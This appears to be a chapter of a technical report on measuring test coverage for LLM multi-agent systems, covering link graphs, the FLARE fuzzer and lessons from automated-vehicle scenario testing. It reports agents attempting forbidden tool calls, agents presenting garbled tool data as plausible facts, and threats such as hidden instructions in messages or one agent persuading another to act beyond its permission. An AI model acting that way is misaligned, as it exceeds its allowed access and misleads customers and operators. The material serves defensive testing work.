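Row 6 of the nine-row array pairs coordinator B with specialist C, but the runs test that pair only if the coordinator hands over a case. If the coordinator answers every test message itself, the team can finish all 30 runs of row 6 without ever running specialist C. To rule this out, the team needs a list of the links between its agents and a log showing which ones each run used. Developers' own tests often miss this part of the system. Xiong and colleagues sampled 98 orchestration decision points and found that developers' tests left 62 of them uncovered.

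Two proposals work out such a list in detail. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count the links that developers declare in their code. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the orders in which the agents may act and the actions each agent may take.

### The declared links as a graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe a multi-agent system as a graph:

$$G = (V_A,\ V_T,\ E_{\text{allow}},\ E_{\text{restrict}},\ E_{\text{del}})$$

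$V_A$ is the set of agents and $V_T$ the set of tools. The other three sets contain links: the tools each agent may call, the tools it must not call, and the hand-offs from one agent to another. An agent counts only if a case can reach it from the starting agent. If a developer deletes the last hand-off to an agent but leaves its code in place, that agent drops out of the list.

The graph gives four lists of obligations, each with its own criterion and its own coverage fraction.

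The airline system, with its triage agent, question-answering agent and seat-booking agent, has 13 obligations:

| Criterion | What exercises one obligation | Obligations in the airline system |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The agent appears in the log | 3 |
| Allowed tools | The agent calls the tool | 2 |
| Restricted tools | The log records a refusal, a block or a forbidden attempt | 4 |
| Hand-offs | Control passes from one agent to the other | 4 |

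The airline system has two tools. Only one agent may use each tool and the other two may not, which gives the four restrictions. The four hand-offs run from the triage agent to each of the other two agents and back.

The same method gives the refund service three graphs, one for each tool set. Suppose the coordinator has no tools and hand-offs go both ways:

| Tool set | Agents | Allowed tools | Restricted tools | Hand-offs | Total |
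|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Read and refund | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Read, refund and email | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Swapping a model or a prompt adds no tools or hand-offs, so 27 configurations share each graph. A team could exercise all 24 obligations using model A for both agents and prompt version 1 throughout, and report 100% link coverage. If every configuration has to exercise its own links, there are 27 × 24 = 648 obligations, and the nine-row array can reach at most 72 of them. Link coverage therefore can't replace coverage of the settings. A sensible plan is to choose configurations with the array, then check that each one used its links.

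### Getting the agents to use a link

A program can list the links between agents in seconds. Getting the agents to use those links is harder because the tester controls only the customer's message, and the models' responses to it determine which links are used.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh use a language model to write the messages. For each obligation, the model receives descriptions of the agents or tools involved and writes a realistic message that should lead to the intended call or hand-off, without naming the tool or agent. The test software runs the message and looks for the call or hand-off in the log, so no judge is needed. If the link wasn't used, the model is given the result and tries again, up to five times.

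One of their tests needed four attempts to make a general assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one, as the design calls for when the user prefers Spanish. The first message was a request in Spanish for help translating a paragraph, and the general assistant replied in Spanish instead of handing over. The next two messages also failed to produce a hand-off. The fourth was a request for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed over.

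The coverage report records that hand-off as exercised, but a single tick would make it look more dependable than it was. A team should also look at the three failed attempts, because real customers are more likely to write in Spanish than to ask for a transfer. The test oracle determines whether the assistant was wrong to answer those messages itself.

The experiment covered ten systems built with OpenAI's agent toolkit, taken from OpenAI's examples and public projects. Both the message writer and the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

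| Systems | Allowed tools used | Hand-offs used | Forbidden calls provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small ones, including the airline | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Venture-capital system with 12 agents | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 132 |
| Investment adviser | 13 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| Four others | 14 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 11 of 93 |
| All ten | 45 of 65 (69%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 23 of 248 (9%) |

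These and the 49 agents make up the 403 obligations. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for tools and 36 of 48 for hand-offs, but only the figures in its results tables add up to 403.

Most of the links the tests missed were two or more hand-offs away from the starting agent, or led to one of several specialists with overlapping jobs. But 11 of the 20 missed tool links were in the investment adviser, and many of those were hand-offs that the extraction program had listed as tools. The test software couldn't call them as tools, so no customer message could have covered them. Excluding the investment adviser raises the share of tool links used from 69% to 78%. A team should check for links that are impossible to cover before it concludes that its tests are inadequate, just as it would remove impossible pairs from a covering array.

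These are feasibility results, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh say. They ran each evaluation once, so another run could give different totals. They replaced every tool with a mock, so a covered tool link shows that the agent called the tool, not that the real tool would have worked. The evaluation took about 11 hours, nearly half of it for the venture-capital system, so testing much larger systems this way could take a long time.

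Another experiment on the airline system shows that tests can cover a link and still miss bad output. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the mocked tools return garbled data. All the tests passed because the agents called the right tools and didn't crash, but in some replies the agent had turned the garbled data into plausible-looking information for the customer.

Hand-offs have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the toolkit presents a hand-off to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". A hand-off is therefore as easy to log as a tool call. The receiving agent normally sees the whole conversation, but a developer can add a filter that changes what it sees. If a filter in the refund service removed the order number, the hand-off would still count as covered even though the specialist would have no order to look up. A team can add obligations for the content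 of a hand-off, such as cases with zero, one and two order numbers.

### Covering what must not happen

A test exercises an allowed link when the agent does what the link permits. This definition doesn't work for the forbidden calls in the last column, because the agent is never supposed to make them, so we still need to define what counts as exercising a forbidden link.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh require explicit evidence in the log before they count a forbidden call as tested. The call's absence isn't enough, because a test that asks about baggage, for example, doesn't check whether the question-answering agent would change someone's seat. By their definition, a recorded refusal or a block by the harness would count as evidence, but in the experiment they counted only attempts to make the forbidden call.

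That count gives strange results if it is read as coverage. The airline system's agents made none of the four forbidden calls when tests tried to provoke them, so its coverage would be zero. Coverage would reach 100% only if agents attempted every forbidden call, and a developer who improved a prompt so that an agent stopped attempting one would lower the score. Kahani and Bagherzadeh avoid this reading by reporting the 23 attempts as violations, where fewer is better. That is the right way to present them, but it leaves the restrictions without a coverage figure, because the other 225 cases include both those where a test provoked the agent and it didn't attempt the call, and those where no test provoked it.

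In the airline system, some forbidden calls probably didn't occur because the request never reached the agent being tested. Requests to change a seat tended to go to the seat-booking agent, which is allowed to make the change. That is good routing, but if the question-answering agent never received such a request, the test doesn't show what it would have done. In another test, designed to make the seat-booking agent use the question-answering tool, the triage agent tried to use the tool instead. That call was also forbidden, but the system still scored 0 of 4 because each test counted only the call it was designed to provoke.

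A team can solve this puzzle by recording separately whether the agent had a real chance to make the forbidden call, whether it tried, and whether the harness stopped it. Only the chance counts towards coverage. Tan and colleagues separate coverage from obedience in the same way for written rules.

Suppose the refund team tests the coordinator, which must not use any of the three tools:

| Forbidden call by the coordinator | Runs with a real chance | Attempts | Attempts blocked |
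|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay a refund | 30 | 0 | No attempt to block |
| Email a customer | 0 | 0 | No attempt to block |

Coverage is 2 of 3. The coordinator tried to look up orders itself twice, and the harness stopped it both times. It never tried to pay a refund in 30 runs, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of that failure is 9.5%. Nobody knows whether it would send emails. If coverage counted only attempts, it would be 1 of 3, and the refund and email rows would look identical.

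What counts as a real chance takes some judgment, but at a minimum, the forbidden agent should be handling the case and the request should need the forbidden tool. The simplest way to arrange this is to start the test with that agent instead of relying on other agents to route the case there.

The team can test the block directly, without running a model or waiting for one to misbehave. *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, by Martin, Xie and Yu, deals with conventional systems in which a dedicated component decides who may do what. Testers send requests straight to that component and compare its answers with the expected ones. In the refund service, a script could send the harness a refund request in the coordinator's name and check that the harness refuses it. The permission check is ordinary code, so one run with a given input normally settles the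 result. But this tests only the permission check, not the coordinator's behavior. If the coordinator keeps trying to pay refunds and the harness keeps blocking it, the money is safe but customers may get very poor service.

The list of restrictions also needs checking, because developers may not have written it. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes a setting for the tools an agent can call, but none for the tools it must not call. In all ten systems, the total number of allowed and restricted links equals the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools, so every agent-tool pair that a developer hadn't allowed became a restriction.

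Restrictions make up 248 of the 403 obligations, and 132 of those restrictions come from the venture-capital system. A single percentage for all four criteria would mostly reflect coverage of forbidden calls, so it is better to report each criterion separately.

To observe forbidden attempts, the test software also had to provide stand-ins for tools that an agent wouldn't normally have. The 23 violations therefore show where an agent's instructions alone would fail to stop it from attempting a forbidden action, not that the action would succeed in the original program. Such failures matter most if somebody later gives the agent a tool by mistake.

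A list built from the agents' tools leaves out any tool that no agent has. With the read-only tool set, the refund tool isn't in the graph, so the list omits the restriction the company cares about most, that a read-only specialist must not pay refunds. Somebody has to add it by hand.

### FLARE's lists of behaviours and speaking orders

Using every link once still leaves many routes through a system untested. The airline system has four hand-offs, but a case of at most six turns can take 21 routes. A case that bounces between two agents until it hits the turn limit uses the same links as a single trip out and back.

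FLARE counts routes. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied tests and builds on the ones that reach something new. Hui and colleagues explain it with ShortsMaker, an application that makes short videos. A script writer goes first, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from the script, and a director assembles the video. FLARE found that the director could get stuck in a loop. The director was supposed to announce the end of the job after making the video, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row.

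A language model first reads the application's source code and writes a specification of how the agents depend on one another, when the work ends, what each agent should do and how it should use its tools. It then makes two lists.

The first list contains the behaviours of each agent, such as "generate the video" and "end the workflow". The second contains the orders in which the agents are allowed to speak. If the code fixes the order, ShortsMaker has only one: script, voice, graphics, director. If the agents can speak freely, the voice actor and graphic designer can swap places, so there are two. Without dependencies that restrict the order, ten agents that each speak once can do so in more than 3.6 million orders.

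FLARE creates a new test from an earlier one. It picks an agent at random and may change its temperature, switch it to a different model family, do both or leave it alone. If the agents can speak freely, it may also change their starting order. It keeps the task the same because the specification describes the right behaviour for that task. After each run, a model matches the log to the two lists. If either coverage figure rises, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that test and that kind of change.

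These changes would be very useful for the refund service, where they would put different models in the coordinator and specialist roles. But FLARE's coverage figures don't measure how many combinations it tries. It could cover every legal speaking order after trying a small fraction of the 81 configurations. A failure it finds may also occur only with a model that no operator uses.

Finally, one model looks for departures from the specification in the logs, and another checks its findings. FLARE reports a failure when they agree.

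### Does the coverage explain the failures?

Hui and colleagues tried FLARE on 16 small open-source applications (80 to 550 lines of code) built with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. FLARE covered 96.9% of the legal speaking orders and 91.1% of the behaviours (the results for single applications average 91.4%). It found 61 failures, including 5 crashes and 56 of what Hui and colleagues call failures specific to multi-agent systems. Their introduction counts the 61 and the 5 separately, but the results tables include the crashes in the 61.

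The 96.9% average is less precise than it sounds. It comes from 16 applications, of which 15 scored 100% and one scored 50%. An application with one legal order can score only 0 or 100%, so a change in its result moves the average by 6.25 points.

Coverage of behaviours has the same problem as coverage of forbidden tool calls. The model's list of behaviours to cover includes three kinds of misbehaviour: saying nothing useful for three turns in a row, carrying on after the work is finished and drifting away from the assigned job. An application that avoids them therefore gets a lower score. The lowest score, 77.8%, was for a joke-writing application in which FLARE found no failures. An application for designing workflows scored 100% and had five failures and a crash. All 16 applications score 100% when the misbehaviours are excluded, so the missing 9% consists entirely of misbehaviours that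 did not occur.

The comparison with three other fuzzers makes it harder to credit coverage for the failures:

| Method | Speaking orders covered | Behaviours covered | Behaviours without misbehaviour | Crashes found | Other failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 96.9% | 91.4% | 100% | 5 | 56 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 84.4% | 90.1% | 100% | 6 | No check for them |
| Frelatage | 87.4% | 82.1% | 97.3% | 4 | No check for them |
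| PythonFuzz | 71.9% | 79.1% | 94.0% | 2 | No check for them |

LLM-Fuzzer, which varies the user's message, covered practically the same behaviours as FLARE and found one more crash. It found none of the other 56 failures because it had no oracle to detect them. In one application, for example, an agent analysed property listings in Milan when it had been told to analyse listings in Rome, a mistake that doesn't cause a crash. LLM-Fuzzer's runs may have contained dozens of such mistakes. Checking its logs with FLARE's two judging models would show how many extra failures FLARE finds because of how it chooses tests. Without that check, the experiment is good evidence that an oracle helps find failures, but weak evidence that pursuing coverage does.

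Another reason for doubt is that FLARE reported more failures at lower coverage when Hui and colleagues replaced its model, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro. Coverage fell to 90.6% of speaking orders and 81.6% of behaviours, while the number of multi-agent failures reported rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, which is plausible, but some of the extra reports could be false alarms.

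Coverage and failures moved in opposite directions, probably because the same model writes the lists, matches the logs to them and looks for failures. If the model lists more behaviours, the denominator grows, and the percentage can fall even though the testing is just as thorough. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the specifications and found 61 of 64 parts correct with GPT-4.1 and 63 with Gemini. That supports the oracle, but it doesn't show that the lists of behaviours and speaking orders are complete, and a coverage percentage depends on their completeness. A team using this method should have somebody review those lists, then freeze them before comparing sets of tests.

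Most of the failures also had little to do with links. Of the 56 failures, 25 were agents doing their own tasks badly and 16 involved tools. Another 4 were agents speaking out of order, and 11 were systems that stopped too early or failed to stop. Even if all 15 in these last two groups count as coordination failures, they make up about a quarter of the total. The director's loop shows that coordination failures can be serious, but a single agent could also have confused Rome with Milan.

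### Agents that choose or create their partners

Both methods need a list of agents and links before testing starts. Some systems make this list easy to get. In Docker's agent software, the hand-off tool works only with agents declared in the same configuration file, so a tester can find every possible hand-off in that file. Contacting a remote agent requires a different set of tools.

Other systems change their links as they run. Even in OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can attach a function that switches a hand-off on or off during a run, so the declared graph may include links that are unavailable in a given case. *DyTopo* (2026) goes further by choosing new links in each round. Its agents describe in words what they need and what they can offer, and the system connects those that match. A developer agent offering code might connect to a tester agent in one round but not in another. One could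 list every possible pair of agents, but testing each pair once would show little about whether the system connects the right agents at the right time.

Agents can also create other agents. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes MAGIS, a programming system whose manager creates one developer agent for each file that may need changes. In another system, SoA, "mother" agents create "child" agents, which can create more of their own, depending on how complicated the task looks. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* coordinates up to 300 agents with no predefined roles or workflow. Three hundred agents have 89,700 possible one-way links, and the next task may involve a different set of agents.

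Testing each agent thoroughly doesn't cover the links between agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers validate agents, concludes that scores for single agents can't reveal failures of the group. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods, finds no general way to prove properties of an arbitrary arrangement of agents from properties of its parts. It does regard a narrower problem as manageable: checking that the rules for messages between agents can't cause a deadlock or give an agent more authority than it should have.

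A tester can still count kinds of links. MAGIS may create two developers or twenty, but its manager always gives them work and they always report back, so those are two obligations at any team size. The rules for creating agents add more obligations. *MANTA* (2026) describes a system that redesigns its own team. Before a new design runs, the software checks the agents' roles and groups, looks for circular attachments and enforces a limit on the number of agents. Testers can list these rules and give the checker at least one design that breaks each of them, even though they can't list every design the system might propose.

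The number of agents should be on the list too. Suppose the refund coordinator could create one specialist for each order in a customer's message. A message about one order would use both kinds of link, from coordinator to specialist and back, but it could not reveal two specialists refunding the same order. The tests also need messages with no orders, with two orders, with the same order mentioned twice, and with more orders than the coordinator may create specialists for.

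## What can be taken from scenario-based testing of automated vehicles?

The refund team could cover every pair of settings and every link between its agents without testing a customer who writes in Spanish while the payment system is down. Languages and outages come from outside the system, so neither the configuration table nor the graph of agents lists them. Engineers of automated vehicles face the same problem on a much larger scale, since no design document lists everything a car may meet on the road. They declare the conditions a car is designed for, describe the situations that can arise in those conditions, and measure how many of those situations the tests include.

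### Why not just count kilometres?

The traditional way to show that a driving function is safe is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions that rely on complex sensors and software, turns this into a required distance. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. This must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than that, the car must drive this far without a single unjustified braking:

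$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

The calculation is the same as for clean runs, with kilometres in place of runs. When α is 5%, the numerator is about 3. If one event per million kilometres is acceptable, the cars must drive 3 million kilometres, which takes 20 cars 300 days at 500 km a day each. A single unjustified braking fails the test, and the engineers have to fix the system and start again. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) cites an argument that proving fully automated cars safer than human drivers through road testing would take billions of kilometres.

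The distance a car has driven also doesn't show which conditions it encountered. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a fatal crash that involved four conditions at once: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A fleet could drive for years without encountering that combination, and its mileage wouldn't show that the combination was missing.

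### A cut-in at three levels of detail

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. This report calls the equivalent for agents the operating domain. PEGASUS, a German research project, divided a car's surroundings into six layers, including the shape of the road and the weather, so that engineers could describe those surroundings systematically.

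Within the domain, engineers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language. A logical scenario turns it into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter. Here is a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, with illustrative ranges:

| Level | Cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car |
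| Logical | Automated car at 80 to 130 km/h; other car at 60 to 130 km/h; gap of 5 to 60 m; lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds |
| Concrete | 110 km/h; 80 km/h; 20 m; 3 seconds |

In the concrete scenario, the automated car is 30 km/h faster, so the gap closes in 2.4 seconds if neither vehicle brakes. Four numbers are enough for another laboratory to repeat the test.

The ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers choose a step size for each parameter. With speeds every 10 km/h, gaps every 5 m and durations every second, there are 2,880 scenarios. Halving every step gives 34,155. A team that has run all 2,880 has covered 100% of the coarse grid but only 8% of the fine one.

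Testing on a grid makes sense if the car behaves smoothly between grid points, so that a car that copes with gaps of 20 m and 25 m also copes with 22 m. Betschinske and colleagues report that this doesn't hold in general, and that a survey of the field found no method for ensuring it. Even for cars, full coverage of the parameter ranges depends on an assumption that the tests don't check.

### Covering the domain or covering the data

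Many teams find their scenarios in recordings of real traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses different measures to assess whether the collected scenarios include everything relevant in the operating domain and whether they account for everything relevant in the recordings.

For the domain, they sort scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags, such as "truck nearby". If *C* is the set of categories, *L* is the set of tags, and *N*(*l*, *c*) is the number of scenarios in category *c* with tag *l*, then

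$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C}\min\big(n,\ N(l,c)\big)$$

The team chooses a minimum number of examples, *n*, for each combination of tag and category, so that a thousand examples of one combination cannot make up for the absence of another.

For the recordings, the simplest measure looks at each moment *t* in the set of recorded moments *T* and counts the scenarios in progress, *M*(*t*):

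$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\min\big(n,\ M(t)\big)$$

With *n* set to 1, this is the share of recorded time that at least one scenario describes. Another measure counts road users. If *A* is the set of relevant ones, for instance every vehicle that came within 50 m, and *B* is the set that plays a part in some scenario, then

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{actor}} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

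A vehicle might play its part only when it is far away and drop out of every scenario once it comes close. The last measure therefore checks each vehicle *a* over the period *T*ₐ in which it was relevant, where *K*(*a*, *t*) is the number of scenarios that include it at time *t*:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{actor, time}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{t \in T_a}\min\big(1,\ K(a,t)\big)$$

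De Gelder and colleagues tried all four on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, including 2,992 cut-ins. With 18 tags, every combination had at least ten examples, so tag coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, it was about 97%, calculated from the published counts. The rarest combination, a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle moved to the right, had 12 examples.

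None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or road type. The 100% is a real result about how vehicles move around one another, but a team that wanted to cover driving in rain would need other tags and probably other recordings.

The scenarios described about 75% of the recorded time, and adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", would have raised this to 100%. They covered all vehicles ahead in the same lane up to 10 m. At 15 m they missed some, mostly in traffic jams, where the second vehicle ahead is also close but no category included it. Counting vehicles in other lanes or behind lowered the coverage of vehicles much further.

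These scores are easy to inflate. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would describe every moment of any recording while missing most of what matters. Software that detects scenarios that aren't there also raises the score. Adding categories to describe more of the recordings, however, tends to lower tag coverage, because the new categories are often rare and have few examples for each tag. A team that reports only one of the two kinds of coverage can therefore raise that score while the unreported one falls.

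More recent methods are meant to avoid hand-made categories. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. They represent each moment of traffic as a graph in which the nodes are vehicles and the links show which vehicles are ahead of, beside or driving towards each other. One of their methods finds small standard patterns in the graph and reports the share of vehicles in at least one pattern. The other trains a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that testers can spot clusters and outliers without defining categories first. The second method could be useful for agents' logs, which also lack a good list of categories, but a person would still need to decide whether an outlier matters.

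### Weighting scenarios by how often they happen

A coverage figure counts a rare scenario and a common one equally, while the risk to the public depends on exposure. An approach by de Gelder and colleagues, which Betschinske and colleagues summarise, identifies the scenarios in the domain, estimates how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulates the car's response and adds up the expected failures:

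$$\text{expected failures per hour} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i$$

Here λᵢ is how often scenario *i* occurs per hour and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the car fails in it. Suppose ordinary cut-ins happen five times an hour and the car fails in one in a million of them, while very close cut-ins happen once every ten hours and the car fails in one in a thousand of them. The very close cut-ins are 50 times rarer but cause 20 times as many failures.

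Testers can also use importance sampling, which means running hard cases more often than they occur in traffic and correcting for this in the results. If 1% of cut-ins in real traffic are very close but half of the tested ones are, each failure in a close cut-in counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a failure. Ten failures in 1,000 tests, all in close cut-ins, then give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 5,000 cut-ins in real traffic, compared with an uncorrected rate of 1 in 100.

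The sum leaves out any scenario nobody has identified, however well the team has estimated the others. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance cars must drive, including scenario-based testing, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They also looked for a published threshold for how much scenario coverage is enough and found none.

### What the standards and UN rules ask for

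ISO 21448 requires test methods that sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, including both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For the unknown ones, it recommends exploring real traffic and running fleets for a long time. ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating safety. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using two related standards, ISO 34503 and ISO 34504, to describe the domain and choose the tags. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 include defining coverage criteria and measuring coverage.

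The newest requirements are the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which the United Nations' forum for vehicle standards adopted in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries voted on identical rules under two agreements, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to come into force in January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, manufacturers will need a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. A session report on the drafts, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, says that they rely more on these safety processes than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

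How an authority should judge coverage under the rules is a matter for guidance. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), recommends considering the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario, the rules of the road, and how these four depend on one another. According to the proposal, none of the four is enough by itself. This is a good precedent for agents. Vehicle regulators have not settled on a single coverage percentage after decades of work on a far more physical problem, so a company that reports one for its agents should expect some scepticism.

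### An operating domain for the refund service

An operating domain for the refund service might look like this:

| Part of the domain | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers asking about up to three of their own orders | People asking about somebody else's order |
| Languages | English and Spanish | All others |
| Tool states | Order records and payments working, slow or down | Order records that are wrong |
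| Other agents | A customer's own shopping assistant | Agents run by suppliers |
| Attackers | Dishonest customers; instructions hidden in a message or an order note | Anyone who controls one of the two agents or the harness |

The fourth row is easy to forget. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may believe it controls every agent in its system when a customer is using an agent to write their messages. A system of two agents then has a third, which the company didn't configure.

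For the last row, *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes four positions for an attacker: outside the system, controlling content or services that the system uses; acting as the user; controlling a participating agent; and controlling shared components, such as the router or the stored data. The domain above includes only the first two. Leaving out the others is reasonable if the company defends against them elsewhere, but a reader of the coverage report needs to know that they were left out.

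In ISO 21448, the search for hazards extends beyond the operational design domain. Tests of the refund service should also go beyond its domain, because people will certainly write to it in French or ask about a neighbour's order. The team needs scenarios that check whether the service declines such requests or passes them to a person.

A scenario from inside the domain can go through the same three levels as the cut-in:

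| Level | Lost payment confirmation |
|---|---|
| Functional | A refund goes through, but the connection fails before the specialist receives the confirmation, and the customer asks where the money is |
| Logical | Outage of 10 seconds to 10 minutes; customer writes again after 5 seconds to 5 minutes; English or Spanish; one to three orders; the coordinator or the specialist has the case |
| Concrete | 2 minutes; 30 seconds; Spanish; one order; the coordinator has the case |

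The service passes if it pays exactly once and tells the customer nothing about the payment that it can't confirm. The tester has to start each run from a prepared conversation in which the right agent already has the case.

Four outage lengths, three delays, two languages, three numbers of orders and two agents give 144 concrete scenarios, or 11,664 when combined with the 81 configurations. The five scenario parameters can become additional factors in a covering array. Covering every pair of values across the nine factors then takes at least 12 runs and probably fewer than 20, not counting repeats.

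The cut-in test can be repeated from its four numbers alone, but the five values here leave open how the customer words the message, and there are many ways to ask where the money is. The team therefore also has to save either the exact message or the instructions, model and version of the simulated customer that writes it.

### Measuring coverage of refund scenarios

De Gelder and colleagues' measures transfer to the refund service with little change. Suppose the team has collected test conversations in three categories and counts how many have each of three tags:

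| Category | In Spanish | Payments down | Customer uses an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request within 30 days | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Late request | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Second request for the same refund | 10 | 5 | 1 |

If one example of each combination is enough, coverage is 8 out of 9, or 89%. If the team wants ten of each, the counts, capped at ten, are 10, 10 and 6 in the top row, 10, 3 and 0 in the middle, and 10, 5 and 1 at the bottom. The total is 55 out of 90, or 61%. The table is more useful than either percentage because it shows that nobody has tested a customer's assistant arguing for a late refund, which is the kind of task a customer might give it.

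To find situations missing from its list, the team can mark every message in real conversations that some scenario describes. Many of the unmatched messages may be customers saying thank you, but some may be requests that nobody thought of. The person or model that does the matching will make mistakes, and accepting loose matches raises the score, as it does with the cars.

Exposure can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the company accepts that 1 customer in 10,000 is told a refund is coming and never gets it. Showing directly that the rate is no higher, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 runs without this failure. But a premature promise does this harm only if the payment then fails. If that happens after 1 premature promise in 50, the company can accept premature promises in 1 case out of 200, which takes about 600 runs without a premature promise to show. Betschinske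 and colleagues describe the same step for cars, where unjustified braking causes harm only if, for instance, another car is close behind.

The team has to estimate the 1 in 50 failure rate from cases with a premature promise, not from all payments, because a slow payment system might make both premature promises and failed payments more likely. If 1 in 5 payments fails after such a promise, the limit drops to 1 case in 2,000, and the team needs about 6,000 clean runs.

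### Failure catalogues as a source of scenarios

Vehicle engineers can draw scenarios from crash statistics and decades of traffic research. The nearest equivalents for agents are catalogues of how multi-agent systems fail. The best known is probably MAST (Multi-Agent System failure Taxonomy). *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) lists MAST's three categories as problems in system design, coordination between agents and verification. For the refund service, these could suggest scenarios in which an agent lacks a clear role, a hand-off loses information or nobody checks a refund against the customer's request.

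Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six kinds of failure that can occur even when one organisation controls all the agents. Each suggests at least one scenario:

| Failure | Scenario for the refund service |
|---|---|
| Errors that cascade | The coordinator reads day 40 as day 4, and the specialist pays without checking |
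| Poor communication | The customer mentions two orders, and the hand-off includes one |
| Similar models failing together | Both agents run model A and misread the same ambiguous date |
| Conformity | The coordinator says a late refund is fine, and the specialist goes along with it |
| Wrong assumptions about another agent | The specialist assumes that the coordinator has checked who the customer is |
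| Conflicting goals | One agent's prompt rewards closing cases quickly and the other's rewards refusing refunds, so the case goes back and forth |

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues adds several more failures. For example, an agent that lacks permission to do something may persuade another agent to do it, or one customer's data may appear in a reply to another customer. The report also cites a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using different models for the coordinator and the specialist therefore reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it.

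A catalogue protects well against forgetting a whole kind of failure, and a team can report how many of its entries have at least one scenario. That figure measures coverage of the catalogue, not of the refund service's dangers. Reid and colleagues call their 2026 selection "selective rather than exhaustive", and a list compiled from other companies' systems won't include a fault specific to the refund service. The catalogues don't provide exposure figures either. One study they cite traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination, but that share depends on which systems and tasks its researchers examined.

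### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Most of the scenarios in that table would never arise in a test of one agent. Suppose the specialist decides correctly whenever the hand-off includes the purchase date, and its testers always include it. Suppose also that the coordinator's tests check only whether it sends refund requests to the specialist, and it always does. Both agents score 100%. In use, the coordinator sometimes leaves out the date, the specialist assumes the purchase was recent, and the customer gets a refund on day 40.

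A tester wrote the hand-offs used to test the specialist, but in the real service the coordinator's model writes them. Replacing that model changes the hand-offs, so the specialist's old score may no longer apply even though the specialist hasn't changed.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report gives a similar example, in which a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate but incomplete request to a booking agent. The agent usually handles requests from head-office executives, so it books a business-class flight from the wrong city. Neither step is an obvious error by itself.

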